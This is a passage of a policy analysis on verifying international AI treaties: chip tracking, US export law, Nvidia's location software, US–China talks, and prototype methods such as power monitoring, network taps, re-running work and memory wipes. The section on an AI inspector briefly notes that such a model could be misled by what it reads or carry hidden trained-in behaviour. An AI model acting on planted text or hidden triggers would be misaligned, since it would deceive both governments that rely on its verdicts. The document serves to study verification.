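The keys are another weakness. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that an adversary with physical access to a chip might extract its key and use it to answer in the chip's place. A smuggler might find this too difficult, but a state laboratory could work on it for years, which supports the doubts in the MIRI draft about relying on location firmware against states. Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by their physical differences instead of by keys, and report up to 100% accuracy in small tests.

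### CSET's comparison of methods

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET compared timed signals with alternatives including physical, video and mail-in inspections, inventory software, satellite positioning, and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and found that only timed signals and physical inspections met all four criteria. Avellar is more willing to use video walkthroughs directed by an auditor, but concedes that a smuggler could stage one or generate one with AI.

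They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate what timed signals and physical inspections would cost and how many diverted chips each would find. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did. But Feldgoise told Tavenner that timed signals have "serious limitations". The team recommends combining them with a small number of physical inspections, which are especially useful for following up suspicious results. Feldgoise thinks nobody can know how much smuggling the method would deter.

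This is good evidence for BIS, which needs leads and has a limited budget. A treaty partner would care less about how many diverted chips the search finds per dollar than about how many it would miss if a state had prepared for it, which a simulation of smugglers doesn't measure.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

American law does not yet require location checks on exported chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a House committee passed it in March 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last senator whose consent the sponsors needed agreed on 3 December 2026 to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

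The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location or inventory check on advanced AI chips sent abroad. It would not require a way to switch the chips off. Companies would hold the location data and tell the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to the Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill.

In 2025, industry groups called the requirements burdensome and asked for a review of whether they were technically feasible. Critics thought the 180-day deadline unrealistic because major changes to a chip take two to three years. James Petrie, a specialist in chip security, replied that Nvidia's processors already contained the necessary key.

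Events have mostly supported Petrie. By December 2025 Nvidia had built optional location software, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025). In November 2026 Nvidia began to require the software, called Fleet Intelligence, from cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted official partner status. By default the software shared locations with neither Nvidia nor the US government, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (specialist AI cloud companies) outside the United States. Nvidia will be able to verify the chips' identities and locations during BIS inspections, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia also plans physical checks after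 delivery.

Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had the equivalent of about 22 million H100s at the end of 2025, so the software covers roughly 1% of that stock even if all the chips it tracks are recent models. Nobody has published how often it fails to locate an honest customer's chips or whether it has exposed a dishonest customer.

### What the tracking leaves out

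Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the Chip Security Act, summarised its purpose as "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". Chips that stay in the United States would need no tag, though China would most want to count those. Nvidia's requirement for neoclouds also applies only abroad. A rival could watch the system for years and learn almost nothing about how many chips American companies or agencies have.

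A chip's location is also weak evidence of who is using it. Tech Policy Press gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might run regional services for an American company or train a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Many Chinese companies have rented Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, which was generally legal. On 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule that will require licences for overseas data centres that provide significant computing capacity to Chinese companies, and for most shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole* notes that the rule exempts qualifying shipments to American-owned companies in those countries, provided they are reported. To enforce the rule, officials will need cloud companies' customer records as well as chip locations.

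The system doesn't cover chips that China makes itself, and outsiders disagree about how many there are. The Center for AI Safety says Huawei can make only 200,000 AI chips a year. The research firm SemiAnalysis rates China's capacity higher, and forecast that SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's chips, would soon have enough capacity to stop limiting Huawei's output. SemiAnalysis's and Bloomberg's estimates of Huawei's 2025 production differ by about 50%.

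Analysts reach such different totals because they have to estimate, then multiply, three numbers that factories keep secret: how many silicon wafers go to AI chips, how many chips fit on each wafer, and what share of the chips work. For example, a factory that used 1,000 wafers a month, with 80 chips on each, would make 288,000 working chips a year if 30% worked and 576,000 if 60% did. The number of wafers used for AI chips can also change quickly. SemiAnalysis conservatively put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month and expected Huawei's AI chips to need at most 20,000 of them. If the government told SMIC to make fewer phone chips and more AI chips, the factory would look the same from outside.

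Even a factory's own sales records can be wrong about who is buying its chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports an allegation that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from TSMC in Taiwan. SemiAnalysis thinks this stockpile kept Huawei's production going through 2024 and 2025. If both are right, TSMC's records listed the wrong customers for a large part of China's supply.

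China would face the same uncertainty about the United States. American production totals would come largely from Nvidia, TSMC and the companies that buy the chips. Chinese officials could check these totals against the companies' published accounts for investors, which would be risky to falsify. But a secret government order, or an inflated count of faulty chips, might hide tens of thousands of chips in a total of many millions. Nvidia's public statements would not reassure Chinese officials either, since Huang said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". So the distrust that the MIRI draft predicted would be reasonable on both sides, and tracking exports does nothing to reduce it.

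### China's response

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, which also runs the country's AI filing system, summoned Nvidia over "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with American export rules. A backdoor is a hidden way to access or control a device. The United States had just allowed the H20 to be sold in China again. In a statement quoted by TRT World (2025), the regulator said that US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were mature. The regulator told Nvidia to explain the risks and submit supporting documents.

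The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) connected the summons with Cotton's bill, which was less than three months old. Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely, according to Fortune (2025). The Chinese government thus treated even a proposal for location checks as a security threat, and linked it to remote shutdown, which the bill did not require.

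The complaint may have been partly a pretext. China later restricted imports of the H20, and in late 2025 it banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres to support domestic suppliers, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026). A government that wants companies to buy from Huawei has a reason to exaggerate the dangers of Nvidia's chips. Chinese dealers could also still legally sell smuggled Nvidia chips. But the fear of foreign control has some basis. American researchers have openly discussed using location checks together with remote locks, and IAPS has described them as a possible future tool for regulators.

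China responded to the BIS rule of November 2026 in similar terms. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it "a typical act of economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", quoted in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*. Guo also said the rule went against understandings between the two countries. The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. In these statements, China objected to American control over chips in other countries. It did not address whether governments could count chips under an agreement, so the statements don't show that it would refuse a shared system.

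### The US–China dialogue

In late September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI, which the White House called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments also planned a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the talks to produce a way to report incidents but no comprehensive rules.

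One of them, the China specialist Paul Triolo, said that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other. This arrangement would depend on national rules, which supports the claim that such rules build capacity for an agreement. But the rules would prove little about verification, because neither government could tell from the warnings it received how many incidents the other had withheld.

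In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States also expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). On 19 November, three days after the new chip rule, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that the United States would keep restricting advanced chip sales. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) adds, citing the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that Xi called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control.

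None of these accounts mentions counting chips, checking their location or inspecting data centres. The two governments talked about safety despite the chip dispute, which is mildly encouraging for a treaty. But there is no sign that American chip tracking led China to join the talks or gave the negotiators a model to discuss.

### From denial to a shared system

Export controls are a strange way to demonstrate treaty verification to China, because China loses chips whenever the controls work. Chinese experts who study American tracking have a stronger reason to look for ways around it than to consider adopting it. The United States has only been the inspector in this system, whereas a treaty would also subject it to inspection.

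The controls may even have made a later agreement harder to verify. Legal sales leave invoices and serial numbers that inspectors could use to start a count. Smuggled chips reach their users through front companies and dealers, so the Chinese government may not know who has them all. Even an honest declaration could be wrong by hundreds of thousands of chips.

Avellar nevertheless argues that export enforcement could be used to test mechanisms for broader AI agreements. This is right about the engineering, because several years of timed signals from a few hundred thousand chips would show how often compliant chips fail to respond, how close the servers have to be, and how many false alarms the staff can handle. Negotiators would need these numbers whatever the system's original purpose, and Chinese engineers could repeat the timing tests with their own servers.

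Trust in the keys and the software would be harder to transfer. An American company designed the chips, so Chinese inspectors could not rule out that it had given the US government copies of the keys. Americans would have similar doubts about chips from Huawei. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes easier access to foreign markets for chips with better security features, but excludes countries such as China and Russia because they might circumvent those features. So even people who want to build such systems do not expect them to work on a rival's territory in their present form.

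A jointly inspected design might overcome part of this problem. Engineers from both countries would examine the design and software before anyone used them, then take apart finished chips chosen at random. Each government would run its own landmark servers near the other's data centres. This would resemble the Joint Verification Experiment at the nuclear test sites in 1988. It would also answer the Chinese regulator's summons of July 2025 better than Nvidia's denial did. Whatever its other motives, the regulator was asking for a kind of verification when it demanded documents about possible backdoors.

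Nvidia would be reluctant to show its designs to the Chinese government, which supports its main Chinese competitor, Huawei. Huawei would have the same objection to showing its designs to the US government. An AI processor also has billions of parts, so engineers could inspect a sample and still miss a hidden function. They would be more likely to find one in a small, separate device that only answers timed signals. But that device would show only its own location, so the two sides would still need a way to check that nobody had moved the processor without it.

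## Tests of technology for checking what AI chips are doing

A government could use timed signals or on-site counts to locate every AI chip in a rival country and still not know what the chips compute. The same chips can be used to train a forbidden model one day and to run a finished model for customers, which is called inference, the next. Many treaty proposals would restrict training but allow at least some inference, so inspectors would need to tell the two apart, preferably without reading the operator's code or its customers' data.

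Researchers are working on four approaches: meters and network limits, re-running a sample of the declared work, chips that sign statements about their own use, and AI systems that act as inspectors. The field is small. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting that the Center for AI Safety and the research organisation FAR.AI held that May, counts just over 100 researchers and engineers, some from neighbouring subjects such as chip security.

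### Meters and network limits

Inspectors can use an electricity meter to set an upper limit on how much computing a site has done. At the speed and power draw of an H100, one kilowatt-hour is enough for at most about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, where the MIRI draft's ban begins, therefore takes at least 190,000 kilowatt-hours for the chips alone. If a site full of H100s uses less than that in a year, nobody has carried out a whole run of that size there that year. Newer chips perform more operations per kilowatt-hour, so inspectors also have to know which chips the site holds.

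Total electricity use is not enough to tell whether a busy site is training AI, so inspectors would have to recognise training by its pattern of activity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that classifiers using power draw, network traffic and chip activity have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model.

That accuracy would still produce many false alarms. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 jobs a month and one of them is forbidden. A classifier that mislabels 5% of forbidden jobs and 5% of innocent ones would probably flag the forbidden job, along with about 500 innocent ones. The 95% figure also applies only to operators who cooperate. Nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on disguised work, according to Ansari, and no published study gives the false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use alone.

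Inspectors could instead try to make large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones between groups. A group that could send only ten megabytes a second could still deliver more than a million words a second to customers. But to train one large model, the groups would have to keep exchanging updates to the whole model. If the model had a trillion parameters (adjustable numbers), each stored in one byte, a single uncompressed update would take about 28 hours to send, whereas chips in ordinary training exchange updates many times an hour.

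This would need only small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to read any code. Its weakness is that developers are learning to train with much less communication. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models of up to ten billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. It is unclear whether such methods can scale to the largest runs, but the speed limit would probably have to fall as the methods improved.

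### Re-running a sample of the work

The operator could declare every job, and inspectors could repeat a few of them to see whether the results match:

1. Devices called network taps copy the traffic on the data centre's cables and compute a short fingerprint of each piece. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the data, but the operator can't later substitute different data that would match it.
2. The operator stores the data and declares which job produced each piece.
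3. Inspectors choose some pieces at random.
4. The operator gives the inputs and code for those pieces to a small, isolated cluster, which repeats the computation.
5. Inspectors compare the fingerprint of the new result with the one from the tap.

Choosing pieces at random lets inspectors re-run only a small share of them. The table is based on the assumptions that inspectors re-run 1% of the pieces and that a re-run always exposes a false declaration.

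| Falsely declared pieces | Chance that inspectors find at least one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |
| 500 | 99% |

A match shows only that the declaration is true. An operator who honestly declares a forbidden training program will pass every comparison, so someone still has to determine what the declared code does.

The comparison is also difficult because computers that add the same numbers in a different order can round them differently, so two honest runs may produce different text. At the May workshop, Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that handles this problem for inference. An operator could also set its software to give identical results every time. A commenter in the online discussion of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* objects that doing this for every job would slow down harmless work too and drive serious users to unmonitored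 chips. The slowdown may be smaller than the commenter fears, since the AI company Thinking Machines reports losing about 5% of its speed this way.

Neither side will easily trust the cluster that does the re-running. The operator's secrets might leak if it uses the inspectors' hardware, and the inspectors might see faked results if it uses the operator's. Scher and Thiergart call a cluster that both trust "a tall order". *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, on MIRI's website, describes a design intended to avoid the need for one. Isolated machines do the heavy computing, while much simpler devices, which each side can secure for itself, handle the fingerprints and comparisons. No red team has yet attacked the design in a laboratory.

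Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace re-running. They let the operator prove mathematically that a declared program produced a given output, without revealing the model. The AViD summary says producing a proof has historically taken many orders of magnitude longer than the inference, though researchers have narrowed the gap in the past two years. Sampling also helps. If a proof took a million times as much computing as the original work, an operator who set aside 0.1% of its chips could still prove one output in a billion.

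Naci Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that tapping the traffic between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the centre's price, or under $1 million for a $10 billion site. Traffic between the chips inside is far heavier, and Cankaya expects inspectors would have to phase in taps there.

### Chips that sign statements

Some chips can already sign a statement about their identity and software, called an attestation, with the same kind of secret key that location checks use. A talk published by FAR.AI, *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, explains that an outsider can use an attestation to confirm that a device is a genuine Nvidia chip with the latest security updates. With confidential computing, a program runs in a protected part of the chip that even the machine's owner is not supposed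 to be able to read, and the attestation also identifies the program.

A developer could in principle use this to prove that a training run stayed below a threshold without revealing the model. But Ansari reports that the confidential computing on Nvidia's H100 did not support work spread over many chips, and the largest training runs use thousands. Nvidia has said it will add broader support. Security researchers have also repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from similar protected areas on ordinary processors, and the designers of these systems generally do not promise protection against sophisticated physical attacks.

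Ansari argues that a treaty doesn't need tamper-proof chips, as long as a company would find cheating more expensive than obeying. A state may be able to defeat the protections on any single chip in a specialised laboratory, but doing this to thousands of chips one at a time would be implausibly expensive, and inspectors who took sample chips apart might find the traces. Ansari sees a more serious danger in a state introducing a weakness during design or manufacture, because every chip in the production run would have it.

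One proposed remedy is to put the monitoring in a separate processor, which has a design anyone may inspect and is sealed in a box with the AI chip. Its inventors call it a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. The inventors are confident that some version is feasible, but concede that early ones may have to compromise on security.

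### An AI inspector

Some checks need judgement, such as whether a piece of code is a training program in disguise. A person who reads enough of a company's code to decide will also remember its secrets. An AI system might read it instead:

1. Both governments examine an AI model and agree to use it.
2. They install it on a sealed computer with no outside connection.
3. The operator loads its code and records, and the other side loads its questions.
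4. The model picks its answer from an agreed list, such as "compliant" or "not compliant".
5. Both sides confirm that nothing remains in the computer's memory.

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so a thousand answers carry no more than about 125 characters of text. That is far too little to steal a model, though perhaps enough to reveal an important fact about it. Scher and Thiergart think a mutually trusted AI system could check complex properties without leaking secrets, but only if AI technology develops favourably. Such a system can make mistakes or be misled by what it reads, and whoever trained it may have given it hidden behaviour.

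Engineers have done more work on the last step. Nobody can confirm from outside that a rival has deleted its files, so the rival has to prove it. Sam Dorey's *Memory Wipes* describes a method that the hardware engineering firm Amodo Design is studying. The inspector sends enough random numbers to fill the machine's memory and then asks for them back. The machine can return them all only if it has stored them all, which leaves no room for anything else.

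Amodo wants wiping a rack of AI chips to take minutes. An early test reportedly took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes unwiped. The time depends heavily on how fast data can be transferred, since filling 100 terabytes takes 28 hours at one gigabyte a second and 17 minutes at 100 gigabytes a second. Amodo's wipes are meant to cover whole racks, which would stop an operator from building up a forbidden model between checks. A computer that only housed an AI inspector wouldn't need large drives, so it would be quicker to wipe.

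### Twenty mechanisms

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy sorts 20 mechanisms by function. Seven monitor how people use chips, six verify claims about that use, and seven enforce rules. Ansari also rates how ready each mechanism is, and gives some two ratings because one version is further along than another.

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud billing records, coarse power monitoring, physical inspection |
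| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Identity checks on cloud customers, a chip registry, location checks by software |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype | Counting operations on the chip, proof of training, off-switches built into chips |
| Speculative | A concept with no clear path to a product | Training runs that start only when several governments have signed cryptographically |

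Ansari then judges how well each mechanism suits domestic regulation, a deal between two states, a multilateral treaty, and industry self-regulation. The main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature. For example, one design for counting operations would place 10,000 security circuits on each chip. They would take up less than 1% of an H100, but nobody has manufactured them or tested them against physical attack.

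Ansari acknowledges that the ratings are one researcher's reading of the published literature. The finding also has exceptions. Ansari rates physical inspection and power monitoring as well suited to a treaty, and both can be deployed now. The list also has no separate entry for network taps, which engineers can add to existing data centres. The finding applies most clearly to functions that manufacturers would have to build into new chips.

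Ansari cites an estimate that such functions would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years for enough chips to have them. A programme that began in 2026 would therefore finish between late 2031 and 2034. By then governments might no longer be able to make manufacturers include the functions, because advanced chipmaking may no longer be concentrated in a few companies. Ansari expects that concentration to end between about 2032 and 2036.

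Ansari recommends starting with domestic regulation as a foundation, then adding bilateral and finally multilateral checks. But in the same ratings, cloud billing records and a cloud provider's power to refuse customers score highest for domestic regulation and lowest for a treaty. A country could therefore run both flawlessly for years without testing anything its rival would rely on.

### Six layers

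*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines six largely independent methods, so that a violator who defeats one still has to get past the others. It draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews. The design covers only large operations, defined as thousands of AI chips working for several months, and is meant to work even against states determined to hide violations.

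| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features on chips | Chips keep records for confidential analysis | Untrusted suppliers; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides check traffic against declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment around the chips |
| Analogue sensors | Power readings and re-runs show whether declared work adds up to the site's total | Probably needs separate trusted clusters |
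| Whistleblowers | Staff can report violations safely | Depends on how many staff know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use human, cyber and signals intelligence | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues think each layer, fully developed, could verify compliance by itself. If each had only a 50% chance of catching a violation and the layers failed independently, a violator would escape all six 1.6% of the time. But the same loyal staff could defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews, and a flaw in one trusted cluster could spoil the analysis of both taps and sensors. If each of these pairs counts as one layer, leaving four, the chance of escape rises to 6%. That is still low, so combining methods still makes sense if each layer works reasonably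 well against a state.

Nobody knows yet whether that is true of the technical layers. Baker and colleagues expect that states could probably get around them until researchers make substantial progress on a long list of problems. These include estimating how much power a job should use and building server enclosures that reveal tampering. The layers that rely on people need much less preparation, but their effectiveness is unclear.

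### A data centre that both sides trust

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by a team led from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes re-running work in a neutral data centre that the parties would jointly build, maintain and guard for sensitive checks. Each country's ordinary data centres would produce fingerprints of their work, using either the confidential computing on existing chips or new devices in the network. Their operators would send encrypted data to the neutral site, where a program would confirm that the data matched the fingerprints and then apply the other side's tests, and only the results would leave the site.

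The plan pessimistically assumes that training will be scattered, that algorithms will improve fast, that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover even that work. One suggestion for further research is a data centre in shipping containers, which inspectors could check before the armed forces moved it to an undisclosed place.

The Oxford team expects new functions on AI chips to take several years to reach enough data centres. It also sees no obvious way for a rival to confirm that such chips contain nothing else, since fully examining a finished advanced chip would destroy it. Separate devices could be much faster to develop, because manufacturers can make them with older methods that both sides could watch. A narrow-purpose device might need only several months of focused work, but the team does not estimate how long it would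 take to install network devices at scale. Its estimate for verifying rules on data-centre computation in general is still about five years.

### What engineers have built

Most of this technology has not been built, and the current trials are small. Amodo Design is building a pilot that uses network taps and re-run computations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*.

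Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes the start-up's plan to equip two servers, with eight H100s each, at a government-funded research institute. The equipment will check claims about where the chips are, how they are used, and which model is loaded. It will compare power readings, network measurements and signed statements with a list of declared jobs. Lucid wants to estimate the amount of computation from power use to within 10%, and to detect any unauthorised movement of the chips and any network traffic above an approved level.

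The best feature of the plan is its red team. The institute will decide how to attack the system, and Lucid won't see the test plan beforehand. The attacks will include forged attestations, false power readings, hidden network routes and physical tampering. Lucid and the institute will agree on how to publish the results before testing, and will publish failures too. The American warhead trial of 1967 also tested inspectors against deliberate evasion, but the government kept its report secret. Chinese officials might see a European institute as more neutral than an American laboratory, although they had no part in choosing the institute.

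Lucid has allowed 18 months for the work and says the result will not be "a treaty-grade verification stack". Nobody has worked out how to scale the verification from two servers to 100,000 chips. The target error of 10% is equivalent to less than two chips out of 16, but 10,000 out of 100,000, which could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in little more than a day. Lucid also has a smaller test site in Sunnyvale, California, where outside researchers can try out power, network and physical methods. Its *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* lists one installed cabinet there and does not guarantee that any AI chips will be available.

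| Work | Stage | Scale | Tested by a red team? | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers for power and network data | Working in cooperative settings | Ten types of model | No | 95% accuracy |
| Amodo's memory wipe | Early test | One rack | No | About 24 hours, incomplete |
| Amodo's re-running pilot | In development | One rack of H200s | Not started | None given |
| Lucid's European testbed | In development | 16 H100s | Planned, independent | Targets only |
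| Neutral data centre | Design | – | – | – |
| Counting operations on the chip | Design | – | – | – |

Amodo has published its own assessment of the engineering needed for re-running. *Fides*, an open-source software testbed for one of the methods, lists its grades for 17 areas of work: four active, six not started, seven not on track, and memory wipes uncertain. (These add up to 18, not 17.) Lucid reports significant progress on the algorithms, but says most of the work needed to turn them into a secure system is behind schedule.

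More prototypes could follow soon. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes an Oxford design for a gateway that fingerprints all traffic and blocks hidden messages. The paper estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. At that price, the shortage of tested devices is due as much to how few people have tried to build them as to the difficulty of the problem.

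### Whether existing hardware and inspectors are enough

Scher and Thiergart argue that governments can often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors access to data centres. Inspectors could start visits immediately, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. The Oxford team concludes that states could verify several kinds of agreement today, including one to pool resources for a shared AI project. Existing tools would also help considerably in verifying an agreement to switch chips off, because an inspector with a meter and a camera can see whether a declared site is running.

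The contrary view is that inspectors can't replace technology where it matters most. An inspector can't tell by looking at a busy rack whether it is training a model or serving customers. To find out, the inspector would have to read the operator's code and records, the access governments are least willing to give. Inspections also need many people and can't provide continuous monitoring, as Ansari notes. If a treaty allowed inference but limited training, its inspectors would need taps, re-runs or secure chips, and no red team has yet shown that any of these works against a state.

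Each view is right about different agreements, and Scher and Thiergart hold a version of both. They think that with strong political will, verification is feasible even if governments need it very soon, but also that the vast majority of methods need years of research. A country could now credibly show that outsiders can count its chips or confirm that a site is switched off, but not yet that they can check compliance with a rule on training while the chips stay in use.

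Domestic regulators have limited reason to close that gap because, as MIRI points out, some of these tools would be overkill against companies. Commercial demand may help more. AI companies want to know that nobody has secretly altered the models they run, and customers and auditors want to know that the model in use is the one that evaluators tested. Anthropic has committed to developing a prototype that signs a model's outputs so that others can trace them to a specific set of weights. A company could use such a tool every day for years, but this would mostly test it against careless or disloyal employees, who have far fewer resources than a government.

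## What a national AI measure would have to show

National AI rules have so far produced counts of filings, reports and smuggled chips, but a rival country deciding whether a treaty could work would want different numbers. The table turns the proof-of-concept claim into nine tests with results a government could measure.

| Test | Measurable result |
|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Share of chips, drawn at random from production records, that the register locates correctly |
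| Hidden or misreported use | Share of a state-level red team's violations that monitors catch |
| False alarms | Innocent jobs that the same monitors flag each month |
| Time to detection | Days from the start of a violation to the alarm, compared with the length of the training run |
| Protection of secrets | Number of planted secrets that hostile analysts recover from the monitoring data |
| Military and intelligence projects | Share of the government's own chips under the same checks |
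| Another country's chips | Detection and false-alarm rates on chips designed abroad |
| Enforcement | Hours from an order to a confirmed stop, at a leading company that objects |
| Results that foreigners can check | Share of the results that foreign experts reproduce with their own analysis or instruments |

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks, which helps explain why doing well on one isn't enough. At declared data centres, monitors have to confirm that models and outputs came from the process the operator describes, and that the models have the properties the operator claims. They also have to account for all the computing at known sites, and rule out hidden sites and large scattered collections of chips. A government that did the first three tasks perfectly would still leave room for cheating at hidden sites or on scattered chips.

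### How complete a register has to be

The accuracy a register needs depends on the smallest training run that an agreement forbids. Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second but averages 40% of that because it often waits for data. In 90 days it performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations, so about 320 such chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, where the MIRI draft's ban begins.

If a country registers five million chips and 1% of the entries are wrong, 50,000 chips are unaccounted for. In 90 days, those chips could be used for a training run of about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above every compute threshold in the American and European rules.

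| Run completed in 90 days | Chips needed | Share of a five-million-chip register | Chips that inspectors must trace without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 320 | 0.0064% | 47,000 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | 0.064% | 4,700 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 0.64% | 470 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 320,000 | 6.4% | 45 |

The last column gives the number of randomly chosen chips that inspectors would have to trace to be 95% confident that a smaller share is missing. For a ban at 10²⁶ FLOP, they would have to trace 470 chips and find every one. For a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, they would have to trace 47,000, and the check would fail if somebody had thrown away even one of them without recording it in the register.

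The sample also has to come from a list that the register's staff did not compile. IFP wants American chipmakers to keep track of their customers and BIS to build a registry from their records. Checking the registry against those same records would expose clerical errors, but it would miss any chip that a company had left out of both. TSMC's factory records would be a better source, at least for the chips it makes.

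Most missing chips would probably be broken, resold or listed under the wrong serial number, but a rival can't tell that from the total and has reason to fear an error larger than 1%. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* puts the median error in past intelligence counts of hidden military assets at 15%. It predicts that it would be hard to rule out China hiding 5% of its computing power, and calls for checks at declared sites to account for more than 95% of the computation. Five per cent of five million chips could perform almost 8 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of computing power among the things states can verify now or soon. That may be true of rough totals, but the table shows how much the margin of error matters.

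### Better algorithms and scattered chips

The margin also becomes more dangerous every year. According to Bug's Croatian report *Globalni kapacitet AI-ja udvostručuje se svakih sedam mjeseci* ("Global AI capacity doubles every seven months"), the total computing power of AI chips has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. This estimate is based on company revenues and analysts' reports, not a count of the chips. If a country's stock grew at that rate and its register stayed 99% accurate, the missing 1% could perform 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days this year and 1.7 × 10²⁷ in the same length of time two years from now.

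Better algorithms add to this. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite, training that takes 32,000 chips today would take only 3,600 in two years. IFP thinks the gain may be at least tenfold a year once better data and better training after the main run are included, in which case 320 chips would be enough. With both trends combined, the useful training capacity concealed by the same 1% error would grow roughly tenfold each year at the lower rate and 33-fold at the higher one.

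Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, regard this as a reason to base AI rules on how people use a system and what data it learned from, rather than on compute. That may suit a hospital regulator, but a foreign government would find training data even harder to inspect than chips. A government that keeps a compute rule would have to repeat the inventory test regularly, with a smaller hidden cluster each time, because a pass in 2026 would be weak evidence about 2028.

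When training is spread across several sites, inspectors have to look for smaller facilities. At 700 watts each, 32,000 H100s in one place draw 22 megawatts for the chips alone, and a site that size is conspicuous. If developers could divide the run among 100 sites, each would need 320 chips and about 0.2 megawatts. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* describes a broker who was looking for spare capacity in rural America and found AI servers running in what seemed to be a converted chicken coop. That owner presumably wanted customers, but an owner who wanted to stay hidden could use the same kind of building, and satellite analysts would have little reason to examine it.

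Developers have so far trained only fairly small models over ordinary internet connections, so the 100-site run is a possibility to prepare for rather than a present danger. Monitors could watch the links at declared sites. A commenter in the discussion of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* suggests requiring operators to fully explain all traffic into and out of each cluster. Inspectors would tap the optical fibres and sample them at random, so that the operator could not predict which link they would check. This would not help with undeclared clusters.

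### Catching a determined cheat

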